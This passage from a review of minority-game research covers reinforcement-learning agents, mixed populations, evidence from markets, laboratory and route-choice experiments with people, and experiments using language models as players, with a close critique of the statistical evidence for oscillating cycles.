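At very low temperatures, a single win makes an agent repeat the same choice whenever the same attendance recurs, so the population soon falls into a cycle. If an agent never wins during the cycle, the values of its choices decay until it no longer prefers either, and its next choice can break the cycle. The cycle becomes permanent once every agent wins at least once in it, even if attendance is far from 50. A little exploration breaks these poor cycles but not the 50–51 split.

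The information agents use matters as much as the temperature. In earlier Q-learning models, including the one in *Reinforcement learning meets minority game* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2019), learning suppressed the herding but left large persistent fluctuations. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) attributes these fluctuations to agents considering only their own last action and not what the others had done.

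### Mixing learners with agents who use response tables

In *Dual Reinforcement Learning Synergy in Resource Allocation*, Zhang and colleagues combined Q-learners with agents from the basic game, who keep their fixed response tables. All 301 agents had a memory of three rounds. With that memory, a population of 301 table users would be deep in the crowded phase. The Q-learners chose at random 1% of the time.

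Q-learners on their own produced lower volatility than agents choosing by coin flip. Replacing some of them with table users lowered volatility further, until table users made up about 73% of the population and volatility jumped to a high level. Close to the jump, some runs ended with low volatility and others with high, under the same settings.

Below the jump, the numbers of Q-learners and table users on a given side fluctuated in opposite directions, so their swings partly cancelled. Two clusters of Q-learners contributed little because each mostly kept to its own side. The cancelling came from a third cluster, which tended to choose the side that had won several times in a row. Zhang and colleagues compare this to momentum trading, where people buy what has recently gone up.

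A rough count may explain why the effect stops where it does. In the basic game, table users crowd onto one side with an attendance of up to half their number. Q-learners can cancel the largest crowd only if there are at least half as many of them as table users, which limits table users to 67% of the population. For the next largest crowd, 3/8 of the number of table users, the limit is 73%. When table users are few, some Q-learners don't join the third cluster, but near the jump most of them do.

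### Low volatility without permanent roles

Shao, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Network Analysis on the Symmetric Coordination in a Reinforcement-Learning-Based Minority Game*, used a learning method that adjusts the probability of each choice directly, without estimating the choice's value. Agents play a series of rounds, add up their rewards, and then make the choices that came before high totals slightly more likely. The small steps prevent an early lucky win from becoming a fixed habit.

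With 201 agents and a memory of five rounds, volatility was well below the coin-flip level for temperatures between 0.00001 and 0.005. No agent visibly settled on one side. Individual agents' choices looked disordered over 2,000 rounds, but Shao and colleagues found many pairs of agents that tended to choose opposite sides. After they discarded weak correlations, 804 such pairs remained, compared with 699 pairs that tended to choose the same side.

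The low volatility limits how random these agents can be. They choose independently given the shared history, so if they all chose with probabilities near 1/2, the scatter alone would bring volatility to 0.25. Many of them must therefore have a clear preference after a given history. An agent can prefer +1 after one history and −1 after another, so its choices look disordered over time and it has no permanent side. On this reading, the agents still have roles, but their roles change with the history.

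### Who pays for the smaller swings

Zhang and colleagues describe fixed agents as giving up their freedom of choice for the benefit of the majority, and suggest compensating them. In their game, the fixed agents need little compensation. Half of them are on each side, so exactly half win in every round. Free agents win less often because they tend to move to the side that is about to become crowded. With 600 agents, 10% of them fixed, a free agent wins about 46% of the time. A free agent would gain by fixing its choice, but it has no way to learn this under the game's rules. Compensation matters more when most fixed agents are on one side and that side is usually crowded.

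Agents who randomise cannot profit from a pattern in the others' choices. This does not matter once the patterns are gone, but during a regular oscillation they miss easy wins. The co-action game has a related weakness, because a loser would like to stay put while the others on its side take the risk of moving. Sasidevan and Dhar reply that equally rational agents would all have the same idea and nobody would move, but this holds only if the agents do reason alike.

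Q-learners can reach the best possible total and still share it very unequally. Zheng and colleagues report that in the 50–51 state, most agents have settled preferences while one "pathetic individual" keeps switching. If 50 agents always choose one side and 50 always choose the other, the remaining agent puts whichever side it joins in the majority, so it loses every round while the others win half of theirs. In the mixed population, the Q-learners who follow recent winners also earn less than those who keep to one side, although they are the ones who cancel the table users' swings.

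## Evidence from markets, people and language models

An option in a two-round cycle is crowded in one round and uncrowded in the next, so its popularity in consecutive rounds should be strongly negatively correlated. Few empirical studies have looked for this correlation. Most have measured which choices move together at the same time, or how much attendance varies.

### Steel stocks and house prices

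Huang and colleagues looked for their two groups of options in the stock market. They treated 27 iron and steel stocks in Shanghai as the options and the capital invested in them as the agents. They used daily closing prices between 2007 and 2010 to calculate each stock's log return, the daily change in the logarithm of its price. The number of agents in the model is fixed, but capital can enter or leave the whole steel sector, so each day they subtracted the average return of the 27 stocks from each stock's return.

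They then calculated the correlation between every pair of stocks and sorted the stocks by their weights in the correlation matrix's leading eigenvector, which describes the strongest common pattern in the correlations. The sorted matrix showed two clear blocks, one of fifteen stocks and one of twelve. Correlations within each block were generally positive, and those between the blocks were negative. Huang and colleagues call this "unequivocal evidence" of grouping.

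Part of the pattern comes from the method. After the subtraction, the 27 returns add up to zero every day, so if one stock is above the average, the others together must be below it. Even 27 unrelated stocks with equal variance would have correlations of −1/26, or about −0.04. The leading eigenvector must contain both positive and negative weights, because stocks that all moved the same way could not add up to zero. Sorting by these weights therefore always produces two sets and puts similar stocks side by side, which makes any blocks easier to see.

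Huang and colleagues also point out that the stock at the boundary between the sets had the weakest correlations with the rest. The sorting makes this likely too, since it puts stocks with weights near zero at the boundary. The 15 to 12 split is unremarkable, since assigning each stock to a set by coin flip would produce a split at least that even 56% of the time.

However, unrelated stocks would produce only faint blocks, so the steel stocks probably had something in common beyond the effect of the subtraction. They may just have differed in how strongly they followed the market. For example, suppose 15 stocks move by 1.2% when the market moves by 1%, and the other 12 move by 0.8%. Suppose also that the market has a daily standard deviation of 2%, and that each stock has additional independent movements with a standard deviation of 1%. After the subtraction, the correlations are about +0.08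 within the set of 15, +0.14 within the set of 12, and −0.17 between the sets. This is the same block pattern, produced without any competition to be in the minority.

The larger problem is that shuffling the trading days would leave the correlation matrix unchanged, so the matrix cannot show that the two sets took turns. Checking whether the smaller set had the larger variance, as the model predicts, would not help either, because that also follows from returns that add up to zero.

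A better test would correlate each stock's adjusted return with its adjusted return on the following day. In a two-round cycle, every rise in popularity is followed by a fall, so the correlation should be close to −1. Huang and colleagues do not report it. It is also unclear whether one round of the game corresponds to a day, a minute or a month of trading. A regular daily reversal seems unlikely, because prices are public and traders could profit by buying whichever set of stocks had just fallen.

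The evidence for three groups has the same weakness. Dong and colleagues suggest that their three-round cycle may explain three clusters that Meng and colleagues (2014) found in US house prices. In the cycle, three equal groups pass through the same values one round apart, so the correlation between any two of them is −1/2. But any three series with equal variance that always add up to zero have this correlation, whatever order their values come in.

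Evidence for the cycle would have to show that each group repeats another group's movements one round later, and that each is crowded in one round out of three. Clusters alone show neither pattern, and regional differences in employment or building could also produce them. The length of a round is even harder to define for houses than for stocks. Dong and colleagues offer the model as a "plausible insight", which is fair, but the hypothesis still needs a test of timing.

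### Minority games in the laboratory

Experiments with people avoid the problem of defining a round, because the experimenters set the rules and record every choice. In *Coordination and Self-Organization in Minority Games* (Bottazzi and Devetag, 2002), fixed groups of five people played 100 rounds. The experimenters varied how many past results the players could see. Some groups learned only which side had won, while others also saw how all the players had chosen.

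If five people choose sides by flipping coins, an average of 1.56 of them win per round, out of a possible 2. Bottazzi and Devetag found that groups did better than this on average in every version of the experiment. This leaves little room for large, regular swings, because a group that moved together from side to side would have few winners or none.

Many players tended to repeat their last choice more often than they would have by choosing at random. In the many-option model, agents who stay put make the oscillation smaller, and inertia may have helped these groups in a similar way. Seeing everyone's choices seemed to make players more likely to repeat their own, but did not significantly improve coordination. The later version of the study, *Competition and Coordination in Experimental Minority Games* (2007), adds that players' choices depended more on their own past choices than on which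 side had won. Showing them more than one past round seemed to help the group.

Players in a fixed group can learn each other's habits. *The Minority of Three-Game* describes an experiment that made this difficult by giving people new opponents in every round. The 108 participants, all students in Jena, played 50 rounds in groups of three. In each round, every player filled a virtual urn with 100 balls labelled X or Y, and the computer drew one to determine the player's side. Someone who wanted even odds could put in 50 of each.

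On average, participants put in 49.2 X-balls and won 25.4% of their rounds, compared with 25% for coin flips. This win rate implies a volatility of about 0.97 per player, close to the coin-flip level of 1. Yet only a quarter of the participants chose as if flipping a fair coin. One participant put in 50 X-balls every time, while another regularly switched between 100 and 0. About a third behaved most like reinforcement learners.

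Volatility near the coin-flip level is weak evidence about how individuals decide, because a group can reach it even if most of its members follow some rule, as long as the rules differ enough. Alternation by one player also need not produce alternation in the group. In a given round, a player who alternates between X and Y may face one opponent who does the opposite and another who chooses at random.

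In *The Minority Game Unpacked*, Devetag, Pancotto and Brenner (2011) tried to observe players' reasoning directly by replacing each of the three players with a team of three people and recording the teams' discussions over 100 rounds. The discussions did not support the idea that players deliberately randomise. Teams mostly considered what had worked in earlier rounds, although those that reasoned about what the other teams believed tended to earn more.

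Over time, successful teams paid more attention to their own past successes and less to the other teams. When one team watched its opponents closely, the opponents tended to focus more on themselves. This could help damp swings, because a group coordinates more easily if some players keep to their habits while others adjust to them. Checking whether it did so here would require comparing the sequence of winning sides with the discussions.

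### Commuters choosing between two roads

A route-choice experiment gives the clearest evidence on whether losers switch more often than winners. In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) ran 12 sessions. In each, 18 people chose 200 times between a main road and a side road. The travel time was 6 + 2n on the main road and 12 + 3n on the side road, where n is the number of people on that road. In equilibrium, 12 people take the main road and 6 take the side road, and every trip takes 30 units of time.

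Coordination should be easier in this game than in a minority game, because an extra driver makes a road slightly slower instead of making everyone on it lose, and everyone does equally well in equilibrium. The number of people on the side road averaged very close to six, but it kept fluctuating until the end of every session.

| | Own travel time shown | Both travel times shown | Everyone randomises (equilibrium) |
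|---|---|---|---|
| Average number on the side road | 5.98 | 6.06 | 5.72 |
| Standard deviation | 1.78 | 1.67 | 1.98 |
| People changing roads per round | 4.8 | 4.3 | 7.8 |

In the last column, each person takes the main road with a probability of 68% in every round. The variance in the experiment was about 70% to 80% of the value in that column, and no session exceeded that value. People changed roads much less often than they would have if they had chosen at random. As in the minority games, the population did somewhat better than it would have with independent random choices, but its behaviour did not stabilise.

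Showing people both travel times reduced the fluctuations slightly. Selten and colleagues think this is because people who see only their own travel time have to try the other road occasionally to learn how long it takes. More information does not always help. Kets cites an experiment by Erev and Rapoport in which people decided whether to enter a market, and telling them what others had done sometimes lowered their average earnings.

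To measure how people responded to bad results, Selten and colleagues counted how often each person changed roads after earning less than the equilibrium payoff and after earning more. They combined these counts into a coefficient between −1 and +1. A coefficient of +0.5 means that the odds of changing roads were three times as high after a bad result as after a good one, and −0.5 means the reverse.

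By this measure, 44% of the participants were direct responders, with coefficients above +0.5. Another 14% were contrary responders, with coefficients below −0.5, and the remaining 42% fell in between. On average, losers switched more than winners, with a mean coefficient of 0.28 under both kinds of feedback. This reaction drives the oscillation in the models, but it was much weaker among the participants than in a model where a large, fixed share of losers moves every round.

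Contrary responders expect a fast road to attract a crowd, so they leave it. Their moves partly cancel those of the direct responders, much as an anticrowd cancels part of a crowd in the basic game. Kets argues that the basic game can explain why both responses appear together. A rule succeeds if enough other players follow the opposite one, whether or not it looks sensible by itself.

Selten and colleagues reproduced their main results with simulated players who had four strategies: always take the main road, always take the side road, respond directly, or respond contrarily. These players chose each strategy with a probability proportional to what it had earned so far. Simple reinforcement learning can therefore sustain fluctuations of about the observed size, even when players don't predict each other's moves.

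People who frequently changed roads earned less in every session. Similarly, in the many-option model, agents who keep their option win most often during a steady two-round cycle. But frequent switchers would also do badly under irregular fluctuations if they tended to react too late. Selten and colleagues describe the size of the fluctuations and how individuals responded, but they do not report whether a crowded road was usually uncrowded in the next round. The experiment therefore supports part of the mechanism but does not establish the cycle.

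### Language models as players

Since 2025, researchers have also run these games with large language models as agents. In most experiments, a model receives the rules and recent results as text and replies with a choice. Copies of the same model might herd, because they are likely to draw the same conclusion from the same history.

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested this in minority games with 11 agents. Some agents ran a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the others a smaller one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All of them saw the last three winning sides and their own recent choices. A win earned 1 point and a loss cost 1 point, so agents who flipped coins would average about −0.25. Each mixture played two or three runs of 100 rounds, and the results cover the second half of each run:

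| Agents with the stronger model | Average payoff, stronger model | Average payoff, weaker model | Volatility per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | 0.89 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 | 0.96 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | 0.97 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | 1.60 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – | 2.59 |

A single agent with the stronger model had a small edge, although the difference was within the noise. The edge vanished when the stronger model's share of agents was about 0.13, between one agent and two. At a share of 0.55, or six agents, the stronger model did much worse than the weaker one.

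Chong and colleagues compare this with a simple theory of herding. Suppose that after a given history, each agent with the weaker model leans towards one side with probability 1/2 + ε. Each agent with the stronger model detects this and chooses the other side with probability q. When enough agents do so, the other side becomes the crowded one. In a large population, this happens once the stronger model's share exceeds

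f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1)

They estimated ε as 0.039 and q as 0.737, which gives a predicted threshold of 0.14. This is close to the measured value, but with so little data the prediction could have been anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.25.

The reversal also has a simpler explanation. When six of the 11 agents use the stronger model, they are a majority, so if they all lean the same way they tend to lose, whichever side they choose. As a control, Chong and colleagues calculated what would happen if these six agents shared a rule that ignored the crowd. The stronger model would be 0.28 points per round behind, compared with 0.30 if it read the crowd and 0.33 in the experiment. In the experiment, the stronger model opposed the crowd's lean in only 54% of cases, slightly more than the 50% expected if it ignored the crowd.

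There is better evidence that copies of the stronger model acted alike. In the mixed populations, their choices had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25, while the weaker agents' choices were almost uncorrelated. When all 11 agents ran the stronger model, the volatility rose to 2.59 per agent. In the basic game, 11 agents with a memory of three rounds are already past the crowded phase, so agents with random response tables, unlike copies that share a rule, would not be expected to produce such large swings.

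Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number that it could use to choose differently from its copies. In a single run with six agents using the stronger model, volatility fell from 1.60 to 1.06, but the stronger model was still behind. Few choices appeared to follow the number. The experiment as a whole measured correlated choices and volatility, but not whether the winning side alternated from round to round.

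*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested smaller populations, in which three or four agents decided each round whether to request a resource that could serve only one or two of them. With four agents and room for two, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller models in 53.8%, compared with the 31.25% expected if each agent had independently flipped a coin. The runs also differed in other ways, such as the personalities described in the prompts, so the gap between larger and smaller models may not be due to size.

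How often agents overloaded the resource depended heavily on their personality. In groups of three with room for one, cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds and optimistic agents in 89%, compared with the 50% expected if each agent flipped a coin.

These high rates arose because the optimists asked for the resource nearly all the time. They do not point to a two-round cycle, which would overload the resource in half of all rounds. A measure of diversity in the same runs implies that correlations between agents were weak, typically around 0.1, so the main problem was excessive average demand. Mori and Johnson list the correlation between consecutive rounds among their measures but give no value for it. They also describe earlier experiments by Chmura and Pitz in which human players oscillated and often reached extremes, but they give no figures for these either.

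In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) used seven agents that ran on six much smaller language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters each. The models received a list of recent demand figures and predicted the next number, without reasoning about the game in words. A separate program used the prediction and the agent's tendency to follow or oppose it to set the probability that the agent would request the resource.

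Populations of diverse models that adapted their behaviour caused more overload than the simplest population when the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, and less when it could serve more than that. The simplest population was again a random baseline, in which each agent requested the resource with a probability matched to its capacity.

In the most elaborate version, agents could also form "tribes". They usually settled into two opposing groups of three, with one agent on its own. This resembles the grouping of options in the many-option game, but here the groups consist of agents, and Johnson programmed the rules for joining and leaving them. The tribes reduced overload when the resource was scarce because they limited how many agents moved together. Johnson notes that two opposing tribes can win in alternate rounds, but reports overload and win rates and does not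 measure alternation directly.

The one experiment that followed attendance over time found no lasting alternation. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 agents running GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable when 12 or more agents were inside. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move one square or stay put, and it could message others nearby. Only agents inside the bar were told directly whether it was crowded.

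In all ten runs, attendance rose to the threshold and then tended to settle slightly above it. The agents did respond to crowding. Those inside stayed on their square in 76.5% of steps when the bar was comfortable, but in only 42.4% when it was crowded. Agents outside were more likely to stay put when the bar was crowded.

The setting probably prevented a sudden overshoot. Agents needed several steps to walk into or out of the bar, so even if many decided to move at once, they arrived at different times, whereas everyone in a minority game can change sides in a single round. The prompt also set no goal and no penalty for being in a crowd, and many agents sent cheerful messages about the company. Takata and colleagues found that agents who had already spent longer in the bar were more likely to stay after it filled up, so some of them may have preferred a crowded bar to an empty field.
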